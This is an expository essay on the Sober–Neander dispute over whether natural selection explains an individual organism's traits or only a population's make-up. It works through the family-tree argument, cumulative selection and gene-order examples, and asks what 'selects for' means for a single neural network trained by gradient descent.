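# Does natural selection explain an individual's traits, or only the make-up of a population? The dispute, and what it implies for a neural network trained in one run

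## The question and the terms it needs

Philosophers of biology have long debated the explanatory scope of natural selection. Nearly everyone in the debate accepts that selection helps to explain why humans as a species have opposable thumbs, which can press against the fingertips of the same hand. They disagree about whether it also helps to explain why you have such a thumb. Elliott Sober argued in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) that it does not. On his view, your genes and your growth in the womb explain your thumb, and selection explains only why the human population consists of people with such thumbs. Karen Neander replied in 1988 and 1995 that selection does help to explain your thumb.

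The two sides accept the same biology but disagree about what it takes to explain something, and about what exactly is being explained. Helgeson (2015), in *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions in the Debate over Selection*, calls the issue conceptual rather than empirical, and no fossil or breeding experiment would settle it.

### A population that changes while its members stay the same

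Darwin illustrated natural selection with wolves, in an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* entry retells. Wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey, and so are less likely to starve before they breed. Their pups tend to have long legs too, so long legs spread over the generations.

A trait is any feature in which organisms can be alike or differ, such as leg length. The wolves of one region that breed with one another form a population. Their differences in leg length are called variation, and the tendency of pups to resemble their parents is called inheritance. A mutation is a chance change in the genetic material that a parent hands on, and one may have produced the first wolf with unusually long legs.

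It helps to put numbers on this. Suppose that a population holds 100 wolves, 20 with long legs and 80 with short ones. Pretend, as the simplest mathematical model of selection does, that each wolf breeds without a mate, produces exact copies of itself and then dies. Long-legged wolves leave two offspring each, on average, and short-legged wolves leave one. The next generation then has 40 long-legged wolves out of 120, the one after that 80 out of 160, and the one after that 160 out of 240. The share with long legs has gone from a fifth to two thirds in three generations. Peter Godfrey-Smith's chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* gives the general rule: if p is the share of one type, and W<sub>A</sub> and W<sub>B</sub> are the average numbers of offspring of that type and its rival, the share in the next generation is

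p′ = pW<sub>A</sub> / (pW<sub>A</sub> + (1 − p)W<sub>B</sub>).

For the first step that is 0.2 × 2 divided by (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1), or one third.

In this example, the proportion of the two kinds of wolf changed, but no wolf changed from one kind to the other. The rule is an idealization, because real wolves mate in pairs and their pups are not copies, but the distinction between change in the group and change in its members also applies to real cases.

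Individuals can also change without their population evolving. Sober (2000), in *Philosophy of Biology*, starts from a standard definition of evolution as change in the frequencies of genes in a population. He then imagines two genetically different lizards, one of which grows fat while the other grows thin. There are now more cells with the first lizard's gene and fewer with the second's, but biologists count organisms rather than cells, so the gene frequencies are the same as before. Sober concludes that the growth of an organism and the evolution of a population are different processes.

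A trait type is a kind of trait, such as the opposable thumb, and a trait token is one individual's instance of it, such as the thumb on your left hand. The frequency of a trait in a population is the frequency of a type. Jonathan Birch points out in *The Negative View of Natural Selection* (2012) that even someone who sides with Sober can accept that selection explains why a trait type arises in a population, while denying that it explains the token, your having the thumb.

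### Two uses of "natural selection"

Biologists and philosophers use "natural selection" for either part or all of Darwin's process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these the "focused" and "capacious" uses. In the focused, or narrow, use, natural selection is only the sorting step, in which some variants leave more offspring than others because of how they differ. It doesn't cover where the variants came from or whether offspring resemble their parents. In the capacious, or wide, use, it is a full cycle of variation, inheritance and sorting, which can start again from the resulting population. The geneticist Richard Lewontin's well-known conditions for evolution by natural selection cover the full cycle: the members of a population differ, the differences are at least partly heritable, and different variants leave different numbers of offspring.

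A small case shows how the part and the whole can come apart. Godfrey-Smith describes a population of two large and two small individuals in which the large ones reproduce more, but a large parent has a small offspring, and the next generation again contains two of each. Say that the large pair leave three offspring, two large and one small, and the small pair leave a single small one. If large counts as 2 and small as 1, the average size is 1.5 before and 1.5 after. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, splits the change in the average into two parts:

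ΔZ̄ = Cov(Z, W) + E<sub>W</sub>(ΔZ).

Here Z is an individual's size and W is its number of offspring relative to the average. The first term, a covariance, measures how strongly larger size is associated with having more offspring. The second measures how much offspring differ in size from their parents on average, with each parent weighted by how much it reproduced. In this population the first term is +0.25 and the second is −0.25. Many authors identify selection in the narrow sense with the first term, and on that reading selection favoured large size. Average size still did not change over the whole cycle, because the difference between parents and offspring cancelled the effect of the first term.

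The dispute about individuals depends partly on which meaning of "natural selection" a writer has in mind. If it means only the sorting step, it works on variants that already exist, and the claim that it explains how anyone came by a trait sounds wrong from the start. If it means the repeated cycle, it includes mutation and inheritance, so there is much more that could support the claim. Some of the dispute may therefore be verbal. Most of it is not, because it continues even when both sides agree on what "natural selection" means, and it depends on the words "rather than".

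### Why this rather than that

A contrastive question has the form "why this rather than that?", and its answer depends on the "rather than" part. Helgeson's example is a trip to work. He took the subway and arrived at 9:00; had he walked, he would have arrived at about 9:30. His choice of the subway is therefore a good candidate for explaining why he arrived at 9:00 rather than at 9:30. But it doesn't explain why he arrived at his own office at 9:00 rather than at the office next door, since the subway would have brought him to either. The explanation for that is where he is employed.

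Helgeson puts Sober's question in the same form. Does natural selection explain why a particular organism, O, has an adaptation, a, rather than having another trait or simply lacking a? The organism is the same on both sides of "rather than". A neighbouring question is why O, which has a, is here rather than some other organism that lacks it. Sober accepts that selection can answer the neighbouring question. In his 1984 example, selection may explain why the giraffe population consists of long-necked animals rather than other animals without long necks, but not, he thought, why any one giraffe has a long neck rather than a short one.

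Without their second halves, the two questions both become a vague "why does this giraffe have a long neck?", and Sober seems to be denying something obvious. Helgeson thinks summaries that omit the contrast are misleading for this reason, and the mistake has reached the professional literature. In *What selection can and cannot explain* (2013), Helgeson accused the philosopher Bence Nanay of talking past Sober's position.

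The subway case also depends on what philosophers call a same-individual counterfactual, a claim about how one and the same individual would have fared had something been different. When Helgeson says that he would have arrived later on foot, nobody doubts that the man on foot would have been the man who in fact took the train, since his life would have been the same up to that morning. It is much less clear what would make an organism the same organism if its ancestors had faced different predators for a hundred generations.

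Helgeson uses the common names for the two camps, the Negative View and the Positive View. On the Negative View, natural selection cannot explain why a given individual has one trait rather than that same individual having another. Sober defends this view with an analogy to a classroom that admits only children who can already read at a certain level, and Denis Walsh and Joel Pust, among others, have sided with him. On the Positive View, also called Individualism, natural selection can help explain why a given individual has the traits it has. Neander, Mohan Matthen, Patrick Forber, Nanay and Birch have argued for it. Neander argues that selection over many generations is cumulative, so earlier rounds change what later rounds are likely to produce.

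### Neander's three questions

Neander also distinguished three questions about where a trait came from. The developmental question is how an individual comes to have the trait, given the genes it starts with. For the thumb, the answer is that cells in the budding hand divide, move and die in a pattern that sets one digit apart from the other four. The persistence question is why the genetic plan for the thumb, once it existed, spread and stayed. Natural selection is the obvious answer, at least in part, because hands that could grip helped their owners to live and breed. The creation question is how the genetic plan first arose.

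Godfrey-Smith adapts the last two into a distinction between distribution explanations and origin explanations. In a distribution explanation, we assume that a set of variants exists and explain why some are common and others rare. In an origin explanation, we explain how a population came to contain any individuals of a certain kind at all. He notes that almost everyone agrees that selection figures in distribution explanations. People disagree about whether it also figures in origin explanations, because a mutation has to occur before selection can favour it.

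Neander treated the creation question as the real subject of the dispute with Sober. Walsh objected in 1998 that this misrepresents what they disagreed about. He is right at least about the wording, because Sober asked about one organism and a trait it might have lacked, while the creation question is not about any particular organism. Someone could accept that selection plays a large part in creating new genetic plans and still deny that it explains why you have a thumb rather than lacking one. Neander's position therefore needs a further step, from how the plan arose to how you came to have what the plan specifies.

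### One network and its training

A neural network is a computer program that uses many adjustable numbers, its weights, to turn inputs into outputs. A language model, for instance, takes in text and gives out probabilities for the next word or piece of a word. The network's input-output function is the mapping from inputs to outputs that its weights produce. "Function" here has its mathematical meaning and implies nothing about purpose. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a single number that goes down as the outputs come closer to what the trainers want.

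The usual method of adjustment is gradient descent. At each step the training program works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss with respect to that weight).

A network with one weight, w, can illustrate the arithmetic of training. The network multiplies its input by w, and the right output for the input 2 is 6. With w = 1, the output is 2. If the loss is the square of the error, it is 16, and its slope with respect to w is −16. With a step size of 0.05, the new weight is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, the output becomes 3.6, and the loss drops to 5.76. Another step takes w to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07. Further steps bring w closer to 3, where the loss is zero. Large language models have billions of weights and see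 different data at each step, but they are trained with the same kind of step, usually with refinements.

A run is one such sequence of steps from start to finish. The starting weights and the order of the data are normally random. The seed is the number that fixes these random choices, so two runs with the same recipe and different seeds generally end with different weights. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some point in the run, which engineers can test, go back to or release.

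Unlike the wolves, the network in the one-weight example did not compete with others or reproduce. It was a single network whose weight went from 1 to 1.8 to 2.28, much as a lizard puts on fat. Yet people who work on AI routinely say that training "selects for" a trait, such as helpfulness or a habit of telling users what they want to hear, and they draw conclusions from this about what a trained network will be like.

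In biology, "selects for" has a fairly exact meaning, which owes much to Sober. He distinguishes selection *for* a trait from selection *of* it, and returned to the distinction in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober 2008). There is selection for a trait when having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. There is selection of a trait when the organisms that survive and reproduce happen to have it, whatever the cause. If Darwin's long-legged wolves also tended to have darker coats, and the coats made no difference to hunting or mating, there would be selection for long legs and selection of dark coats. Both terms apply only when there are several individuals and some do better than others.

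The question "why does it have this trait?" is as ambiguous for a trained network as it is for the giraffe. It can mean why this network has the trait rather than this same network lacking it, and then the natural place to look for an answer is the training steps that changed its weights. It can also mean why the network in use is one with the trait rather than a different network without it. If a company trains ten networks from ten seeds and releases the most polite, it can answer the second question by citing its choice among the ten, though that choice did not change any weights in the network it released.

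## Sober's case that selection explains only populations

Sober's argument grew out of a contrast Lewontin drew in 1983 between two ways a collection of things can change. Helgeson traces Sober's reasoning mainly to Lewontin, and to a lesser degree to the philosophers Robert Cummins and Fred Dretske.

### Change with and without change in the members

Lewontin set out the contrast in an essay on Darwin for The New York Review of Books. Some collections evolve because each thing in them goes through a similar change, which he called transformational evolution. The stars evolve this way, since every star passes through much the same stages between its birth and its burning out. The Harvard class of 1950 also evolved this way, getting greyer and flabbier because its members were.

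Darwin's wolves changed in the other way, which Lewontin called variational evolution. The proportions of the different kinds changed, but the individuals did not. Lewontin's example is the housefly. Chance mutations had made some flies less sensitive to the insecticide DDT. When people began to spray DDT widely, it killed the sensitive flies and the resistant ones bred. In time the whole species was resistant, though no fly had become resistant during its life.

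Levins and Lewontin (1983), in *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*, apply the contrast to giraffes. On Jean-Baptiste Lamarck's older theory, necks grew longer because each giraffe stretched to reach the treetops and passed the gain on to its young. On Darwin's theory, some giraffes have longer necks than others, and the long-necked ones leave more young. Levins and Lewontin present this as Darwin's real break with earlier thinkers and say that no other known historical process has the variational form. That may be too strong, since a club that starts to admit only tall people will get taller on average without anyone in it growing. Sober's best-known example is of this kind.

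If sorting does not change an individual, something else must account for its traits. Levins and Lewontin give examples from fruit flies, whose compound eyes consist of many small facets. Normal flies have about 1,100 facets if they develop at 15°C and about 750 if they develop at 30°C, while flies with a mutation called Ultrabar have only about 100. So a particular normal fly has 750 facets rather than 1,100 because it grew up in the warm, and it would have had more in a cooler bottle. A fly with 100 has so few because of its mutation. Sometimes the cause is luck. A fly often has more large hairs on one side of its body than on the other, although both sides have the same genes and surroundings, because a cell that happens to divide a little early can give rise to an extra hair.

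These causes all act on the fly itself, through the genes it starts with or through what happens as it grows. The Negative View holds that only causes of this kind explain an individual's traits. In *Natural Selection and Contrastive Explanation*, a recent defence of the view, Witteveen (2019) writes that only inheritance and development can do so.

Lewontin argued in the same essay that organisms and their environments shape each other, so he would not have wanted readers to picture the organism as a passive product of its genes that the environment then selects or rejects. This complicates the account of how sorting happens, but sorting flies is still different from changing a fly.

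Some years earlier, Cummins (1975) had made a similar point about genes in *Functional Analysis*. He was attacking the common idea that animals today have hearts partly because hearts pump blood, which helps animals to survive. He thought this idea rested on a misunderstanding of evolution. As *Functional Analysis and Etiology* reports his reasoning, an animal has a heart if the genetic plan it inherits specifies one, and what the heart does has no effect on what the plan specifies. He held that natural selection can remove plans from a set but cannot alter any plan in it. Witteveen credits Cummins, and Robert Nozick in a 1974 book, with observations much like Sober's, and Sober with being the first to work the view out.

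### The classroom and the clocks

In *The Nature of Selection*, Sober uses a classroom to distinguish two kinds of explanation. Suppose that every child in a room reads at third-grade level, the level of an American child of eight or nine. We could describe how each child learned to read, say from a teacher or an older sister. This is a developmental explanation, an account of how each member of a group came to have a property. We could also point out that the children took a reading test at the door, and only those who read at third-grade level got in. This is a selectional explanation, an account of why the group is made up of members with the property.

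The test explains why the room holds only children who can read, but not why any one child can read, because each of them could read before taking it. Without the test, the room would have held some children who couldn't read, but those who passed would still read just as well.

As with the giraffes, the two questions involve different contrasts. One is why the room holds only readers rather than a mixture of readers and non-readers, and the other is why a particular child can read rather than being unable to. The child's own history answers the second question, but the histories of all twenty children do not answer the first. Someone who knew how each of them had learned to read would still not know why the room did not also contain a child who had never learned. The selectional explanation supplies that missing information. On Sober's view, natural selection plays the same role for giraffes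 as the test does for the children.

Dretske made the same point with a clock collector. If a collector keeps only clocks that tell the right time, that policy explains why the collection contains only accurate clocks. But a particular clock is accurate because of how someone built it, and its mechanism would be the same if it had never left the shop.

Witteveen gives a similar example. Rose likes blue-eyed partners, which explains why all her partners have had blue eyes rather than brown. Her taste does not explain why her current partner, Thom, has blue eyes, since he had them before she met him and would have had them even if she had preferred brown. The test in all three examples is whether the same individual would have had a different trait if the selector had favoured something else.

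These examples have a weakness as models of evolution, however, because the children, the clocks and Thom all exist, with their traits, before anyone chooses among them. In natural selection, the survivors breed, and their offspring come into existence only after the selection. Selection among parents might therefore explain the traits of their offspring, even if a reading test could never explain why a child can read. Several of Sober's critics have built on this difference, and to answer them he needed an argument about organisms that reproduce.

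### Survival, offspring and dessert

Sober accepts that selection can explain some facts about individuals, including whether they survive and how many offspring they have. If a long-legged wolf outruns its rivals to a scarce deer and lives to raise four pups, selection for long legs helps explain why this wolf had four pups rather than none. This explanation passes the test that Rose's taste failed, because the wolf was already alive when its legs made the difference, and the same wolf would probably have raised fewer pups if conditions had favoured short legs. Sober also accepts that selection can explain why the pups exist, since they exist only because their parent managed to breed.

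This concession can seem to lead to the Positive View, by an argument that Birch sets out in *The Negative View of Natural Selection*. Selection for thumbs helps to explain why your ancestors reproduced. Anything that helps to explain this also helps to explain why you exist, and anything that helps to explain why you exist helps to explain why you have a thumb. So selection for thumbs helps to explain why you have a thumb.

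The same steps also lead to a false conclusion. Suppose your ancestors also did better because they had an appendix. Then selection for the appendix helps to explain why your ancestors reproduced, so why you exist, and, by the last step, why you have a thumb. But the usefulness of an appendix has nothing to do with thumbs. Birch concludes, as Sober does, that the last step is false. Something can help to explain why you exist without helping to explain why you have one trait rather than another.

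In a 1995 reply to Neander, Sober illustrated this with a restaurant meal. A diner's sweet tooth explains why he orders dessert and why the waiter brings him one. But it doesn't explain why he gets cake rather than ice cream, because ice cream would have satisfied a sweet tooth as well. Being served a dessert corresponds to an organism's existing, and getting cake corresponds to its having a particular trait.

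The example shows only that one of the two explanations can hold without the other. If a diner loves cake and dislikes ice cream, his taste explains both why he gets a dessert and why it is cake. Selection might be like that taste. To rule this out, Sober had to show that selection never explains why the offspring have one trait rather than the other, so he drew a family tree.

### The family tree

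Each organism in Sober's tree has one parent and inherits that parent's trait, either G or B. Selection favours G. Organism 2 has B and leaves no offspring. Organism 3 has G and leaves two, organisms 4 and 5, which also have G. Sober agrees that selection explains why organism 3 had two offspring while organism 2 had none, but he denies that it explains why organism 4 has G rather than B.

Suppose that selection had favoured B instead. Organism 3 might then have failed to breed, and organism 4 would never have existed. Or organism 3 might have bred despite its disadvantage, and organism 4 would have inherited G from it, as it actually did. Organism 2 would probably have had offspring with B, but they would have been other organisms. So a change in selection alone never produces an organism 4 that has B. A mutation could have given organism 4 the trait B, but then the mutation, not selection,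 would have made the difference.

According to Helgeson, the general idea behind this is that selection affects both which traits and which individuals appear, and that these two effects are tied together. On Sober's view, if selection had acted differently enough to prevent an organism from having its adaptation, that organism would never have existed.

The full argument needs more premises than Sober stated. Birch's reconstruction combines Sober's reasoning with additions by Pust and Walsh, and the letters below show to whom each step is attributed. "Organism 4" stands for any individual whose traits we want to explain.

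| Step | Claim | Who disputes it |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Selection for G over B helps to explain why organism 4 has G rather than B only if organism 4 would have had B, had selection favoured B over G. | Birch |
| P1 | Organism 4 could not have been the offspring of any organism except organism 3. | Matthen, Forber |
| S2 | Had selection favoured B, organism 3 would have had either no offspring or offspring with the same traits as its actual ones. | Birch accepts it |
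| S3 | So it is not true that organism 4 would have had B, had selection favoured B. | Follows from P1 and S2 |
| S4 | So selection for G over B does not help to explain why organism 4 has G rather than B. | Follows from S1 and S3 |
| W1 | The same reasoning holds for all traits, however complex, and for all organisms, however they inherit. | Neander, Matthen |

From S4 and W1 it follows that selection does not explain the traits of individuals.

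Pust saw that the argument needs P1. Without P1, organism 4 might have been born to organism 2 if selection had favoured B, and would then have had B. Biology alone may not settle whether the same organism could have had a different parent, because that is a question about identity.

W1 matters because real organisms are more complicated than the ones in the tree. Neander argued that Sober's reasoning fails for traits that depend on many genes, and Matthen that it fails where offspring have two parents. Walsh replied to Neander, and Tim Lewens replied to Matthen that sex makes no special difference. Birch grants both P1 and W1 for the sake of argument and attacks S1, because he thinks it sets the wrong standard for what counts as relevant to an explanation.

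The Negative View would be hard to defend without S1. Walsh, Pust and Ulrich Stegmann all rely on it or something very close to it. Walsh, for instance, argues that selection is irrelevant to an individual's genetic make-up because a change in the selective regime alone would not change that make-up.

There is also a good case for S1, because the same standard gives the expected answers elsewhere. If selection had favoured B, the youngest generation in the tree would have consisted of organisms with B rather than G, so selection explains the make-up of the population. If organism 3 had had B and still bred, organism 4 would have had B, so inheritance explains organism 4's trait. The Negative View therefore doesn't depend on a harsher standard for individuals than for populations.

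If this reasoning is right, a longer tree would not help the other side. Take an organism with G at the end of a thousand generations of selection against B. It got G from its parent, which got it from its own parent, and so on back to the first organism with G, which got it by mutation. The organisms with B that died out along the way are not in this line of descent. Their deaths affected how many relatives the last organism has and how much food its ancestors had, and without those deaths it might not exist. But none of those deaths turned a B into a G. Neander's reply concerns traits that need many successive mutations, where the deaths of rivals affect which mutations are likely to occur next.

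### Selection of a trait and selection for a trait

On the Negative View, natural selection explains only the make-up of populations, and Sober's distinction between selection of a trait and selection for it concerns how selection does this. He illustrated the distinction with a child's toy, a closed cylinder divided into levels by shelves with holes in them. The holes are largest at the top and smallest at the bottom. The toy holds balls of several sizes, and balls of the same size have the same colour. The smallest are green. When a child turns the toy upside down, turns it back and shakes it, the balls drop as far as their size allows, and only the green ones reach the bottom.

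The balls at the bottom are small and green, but they got there because they are small. A small red ball would also have dropped through, if there had been one, and a large green ball would have got stuck. So there was selection for being small and selection of green balls. Sober later defined "selection of" exactly. There is selection of a trait if organisms with it have a higher average fitness, a measure of success in surviving and reproducing, than organisms without it. Only selection for a trait involves a claim about causes.

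Because of this difference, one can swap descriptions of the same objects in a statement about "selection of", but not in one about "selection for". In this toy, "the small balls" and "the green balls" pick out the same balls, so if there was selection of the small ones, there was selection of the green ones. But there was selection for smallness and not for greenness.

Human blood is a real example, which Lewontin discusses in The New York Review of Books without using Sober's terms. Presumably we have haemoglobin, the substance that makes blood red, because selection favoured a molecule that could carry oxygen from the lungs to the rest of the body. The colour is a by-product of the molecule's structure. In Sober's terms, there was selection for carrying oxygen and selection of red blood. Lewontin complained that some biologists had made up stories about the advantages of redness.

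The toy also fits the Negative View, since no ball changes its size or colour on the way down. The holes explain why the balls at the bottom are all green rather than several colours. A particular ball is green rather than red because the factory made it that way.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that the theory of natural selection cannot explain even how traits are distributed in a population, because such an explanation has to say which traits there was selection for. He thought that only a Mother Nature who consciously chooses, or a general law about which traits are better for survival, could make a claim about what was selected for true. Mother Nature is a myth, and he thought there were no such laws, since being big is good for some creatures and being small is good for others.

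Sober replied in 2008 that claims about what was selected for are claims about causes, and that biologists often have excellent evidence about these causes, as when agricultural pests become resistant to DDT. He also pointed out that Fodor had admitted that the toy, which in Fodor's version sorted marbles by shape instead of size, selects for one property and not the other because of the way it works. If the way a toy works can determine what it selects for, then the way nature works can determine what it selects for in animals.

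Sober thought that Fodor had left out the environment when he discussed general laws. Biologists use models to predict which trait will do better in a given kind of situation, and do not claim that being big is better than being small everywhere. One such model, by the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher, describes a population in which mating is random and raising a son takes as many resources as raising a daughter. Under these conditions there will be selection for having equal numbers of sons and daughters, and against having more daughters than sons.

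Sober calls statements like Fisher's source laws, because they describe where a difference in fitness comes from. Consequence laws describe how a population will change, given a difference in fitness, and they need only the weaker notion of selection of a trait. If resistant flies leave more offspring on average, we can infer that resistance will tend to spread, even without knowing what makes those flies do better.

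## Neander's case that cumulative selection explains individuals' traits

In her first reply to Sober, *What Does Natural Selection Explain? Correction to Sober* (1988), Neander accepted that you have a thumb because you inherited the genes for one and developed normally. But she argued that a full explanation must also include why your ancestors had those genes to hand on, which requires explaining which traits were common in their population. Since Sober himself held that selection explains which traits are common in a population, Neander concluded that selection in earlier generations is part of the explanation of your thumb.

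In Sober's family tree, the deaths of rivals outside a line of descent never gave anyone in that line a new trait. Neander therefore had to show that such deaths can affect what arises within it. She tried to do so in *Pruning the Tree of Life* (1995), arguing from the difference between single-step and cumulative selection.

According to Helgeson, Neander also thought Sober went wrong by relying on the idea that selection has a "purely negative role", like a sieve that lets some pebbles through and holds others back but makes none.

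### Why a stack of sieves is not cumulative

The biologist Richard Dawkins had popularised the distinction between single-step and cumulative selection in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). He defined single-step selection as a process that sorts things once and for all. In cumulative selection, the results of each sorting go into the next, through reproduction or in some other way.

Neander thought this definition too loose, because Sober's toy satisfies it. The balls that fall through one shelf go on to the next. Yet the upper shelves make no difference to which balls end up at the bottom, because the shelf with the smallest holes would let the same green balls through on its own.

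The toy has no source of new variation between one sorting and the next. Neander thought of selection as a random step, which produces variants, followed by a sorting step. A long series of such pairs need not be cumulative. Suppose the toy's owner pours in a fresh bag of mixed balls from the factory every morning and shakes the toy. Yesterday's sorting has no effect on what is in today's bag. Now suppose the owner sends the balls that reached the bottom back to the factory, which copies them with small errors to make the next bag. Today's bag then depends on yesterday's sorting, and after many days it may contain balls that the factory would hardly ever have made otherwise. On Neander's account, this dependence makes selection cumulative.

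Neander's disagreement with Sober is narrower than it first appears. Witteveen notes that, for selection to explain individuals' traits, she required it to be cumulative and to have worked on compound traits, which need several parts or several genes. Admitting only people who can read to a classroom is a form of selection that meets neither condition.

### Seven holes and thirty balls

She illustrated the difference with a lottery in which balls fall into holes. There are thirty balls and seven holes, and a win requires the right ball in every hole. If the machine clears all the holes after a failed try, every try has the same tiny chance of winning. Neander printed the odds as 1 in 656,100,000,000, but that number is 30 to the eighth power, and there are only seven holes. The right figure is

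30<sup>7</sup> = 21,870,000,000.

This assumes that the same ball could turn up in two holes. If each ball can fill only one hole, there are 30 × 29 × 28 × 27 × 26 × 25 × 24 = 10,260,432,000 possibilities. Her argument does not depend on which number we use. At one try a second, 21.87 billion tries would take almost 700 years. Throwing out the losing combinations is a kind of selection, but throwing out a billion of them does not improve the next one.

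Now change one rule, so that a ball in the right hole stays there and only the others go back into the machine. Treat each open hole as having an independent 1-in-30 chance of getting its ball on each try. While all seven holes are open, one of them will get its ball after a little over four tries on average (30 divided by 7). With six holes open, the wait is five tries, and so on until the last hole, which takes 30 tries by itself. The waits add up to

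30 × (1/7 + 1/6 + 1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 78.

The exact average is about 77, because two holes sometimes get their balls on the same try. So a win that took centuries under the first rule takes a little over a minute under the second. The balls fall as randomly as before. The only difference is that the machine keeps partial successes, so later tries build on earlier ones.

The lottery makes it easier to accumulate useful parts than evolution does. Someone has fixed the winning combination in advance, and the machine keeps a matching ball even though one matching ball wins nothing. Natural selection has no such target. A gene useful only in combination with six others that do not yet exist gives its owner no advantage, so selection will not preserve it for later use. For the lottery to resemble evolution, each step has to be advantageous when it happens. Neander's genetic examples illustrate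 how this can work.

### Genes that have to come in order

Neander's first example involves two genes, one with versions A1 and A2 and the other with versions B1 and B2. A2 is useful by itself, but B2 is useful only to an organism that also has A2. We might imagine that A2 sets the first digit of the hand slightly apart from the rest, and that B2 strengthens a muscle useful only to a digit in that position.

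Suppose that B2 gives an organism 10 per cent more offspring if it also has A2, and otherwise makes no difference. In a sexually reproducing species, genes are recombined every generation, so the chance that an organism with B2 also has A2 is about equal to the frequency of A2 in the population. If one organism in a hundred has A2, the average advantage of B2 is only 0.1 per cent, and in a small population chance will easily outweigh it. Once selection has spread A2 to every organism, B2 has the full 10 per cent advantage and can spread too.

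Here earlier selection affects which variants are useful later, whereas in Neander's second example it affects which variants are likely to arise. In that example, a gene has three versions, G1, G2 and G3. G1 can mutate to G2 and G2 to G3, but G1 can't mutate directly to G3, so G3 can only arise in a line that already has G2.

Suppose a population always has 100 organisms, each with one copy of the gene, and a copy of G2 has a 1-in-10,000 chance per generation of mutating into G3. The wait for G3 then depends on how many copies of G2 there are.

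| Organisms with G2 | Average wait for G3 | Chance that G3 appears within 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 generations | 1% |
| 10 | 1,000 generations | 10% |
| 50 | 200 generations | 39% |
| 100 | 100 generations | 63% |

G3 takes about 10,000 generations to appear if G2 stays at a single copy, but about 100 once selection has spread G2 to everyone. If G3 is also useful, it will spread and give any fourth version many more chances to arise.

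In this example, selection makes a mutation more likely to occur somewhere in the population by increasing the number of copies of G2, not by changing the mutation rate. Each copy has the same 1-in-10,000 chance of mutating whether it is the only one or one of a hundred.

G2 could also become common by luck, which biologists call drift. If G2 made no difference to survival or breeding, a single new copy would still have a 1-in-100 chance of eventually taking over a population of 100. With a 5 per cent advantage, the chance would be about 1 in 10. Selection therefore makes G2 much more likely to spread but isn't strictly necessary, and biologists have to find out how much selection contributed to a particular trait. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) likewise says that whether adaptation or neutral change explains complexity depends on the system and the trait.

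### From the genetic plan to the person

So far the argument concerns how a genetic plan arises in a population. Neander needs a further step to get to you and your thumb, which runs roughly as follows:

1. You have a thumb partly because you inherited a genetic plan for one.
2. You could inherit that plan only because it had arisen among your ancestors.
3. It arose among them partly because selection had spread its earlier parts, which made the later parts more likely.
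4. So selection helps to explain why you have a thumb.

This is a better argument than the one from your ancestors' appendix to your thumb. In Neander's argument, selection for G2 is part of the reason there was ever any G3 to inherit, so it bears on the feature we want to explain.

The argument still assumes that if one thing explains a second, and the second explains a third, then the first explains the third. This does not always hold. In a well-known example from the philosophy of causation, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder explains why he ducked, and his ducking explains why he survived. But it would be odd to say that the boulder explains why he survived, since he would have been safe without it. To see whether the assumption holds in Neander's case, we have to ask what would have happened to the individual with the thumb without the selection.

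The chain looks sound if we ask only how there came to be thumbs for you to inherit, since without the selection there would very probably have been no plan for them. But Sober asked why you have a thumb rather than lack one, and the third step does not cover a version of you without the plan.

### A tree that nobody prunes

The title of Neander's 1995 paper, "Pruning the Tree of Life", refers to a common picture of natural selection, in which life is a branching tree and selection cuts off some of its branches. This picture seems to support the view that selection creates nothing, because cutting off one branch does not make another.

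The objection is clearest in an imagined world where food and space never run out and every organism that is born survives and breeds. Every lineage in our world would presumably exist in that one too, along with a vast number of others, so you would be there, with your thumb. It seems to follow that selection only removed lineages that would otherwise have existed, and played no part in producing your thumb.

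In such a world, the population in Neander's example would start with 99 organisms with G1 and one with G2, and every organism would leave two surviving offspring. After ten generations there would be 1,024 copies of G2, and by the twelfth generation G3 would probably have appeared, without any selection and much sooner than in the population of 100.

Neander argues that the world imagined in the objection lacks scarcity as well as selection. In a population with room for only 100, G2 can go from one copy to a hundred only if the other 99 lines die out, so the elimination of G1 is what gives G2 so many chances to mutate. A fair comparison would keep the limit of 100 and let luck decide who breeds. G2 would then disappear 99 times out of 100, and G3 usually could not arise until G1 mutated to G2 again. Crops in a rainforest can grow without irrigation, but crops in a desert still depend on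 it. Similarly, thumbs could have arisen without elimination in a world with unlimited room, but that doesn't show that elimination contributed nothing to them in ours.

Pruning a real tree also does more than remove branches. Cutting off one branch leaves more light and sap for the others, which put out new shoots where few or none would otherwise have grown. The tree produces all of these shoots, but its later shape depends on the cuts. If cumulative selection works as Neander describes, the tree of life has grown in much the same way.

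### Sober's reply and Neander's rejoinder

Sober replied to Neander later in 1995, in *Natural Selection and Distributive Explanation*. He did not defend the idea that selection is just a sieve. According to *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, he agreed with her that cumulative selection is the basic mechanism by which adaptations arise. But he did not think this changed the answer to his question.

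Sober replies that if selection had favoured the other trait, the family tree would have been different and other organisms would have been born instead. According to Helgeson, Sober took it for granted that these would be different individuals.

The same reasoning applies to Neander's G genes. Take an organism with G3 that lives many generations after G3 first appeared. If selection had not spread G2, G3 would probably not have arisen by then, and the population would consist of other organisms with G1 or G2. This particular organism descends from the first one with G3, so without that ancestor it would not exist. Selection over many rounds therefore greatly affects what kinds of organisms exist, but on Sober's view it still doesn't make the difference between a particular organism having G3 and lacking it.

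The first organism with G3 may be an even harder case for Neander. Its parent had G2, and the gene mutated on the way from parent to offspring. The chance of that mutation was 1 in 10,000, and it would have been the same if the parent had been the only organism with G2. Spreading G2 to all 100 organisms made it a hundred times more likely that some offspring would have G3, but no more likely that this particular one would.

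Neander replied the same year in *Explaining Complex Adaptations*. She thought that Sober's reasoning worked for simple traits and a single round of selection, but that he was wrong to extend it to complex traits. In his examples, both traits exist from the start, and selection only determines which one spreads. Each organism inherits one of them ready-made, so selection does not explain how it came to have that trait. A complex trait such as a thumb needed many genetic changes, and later changes had a realistic chance of combining with earlier ones only because selection had spread the earlier ones. Saying that you inherited the plan for a thumb from your parents, and they from theirs, does not explain why such an improbable plan existed to be inherited.

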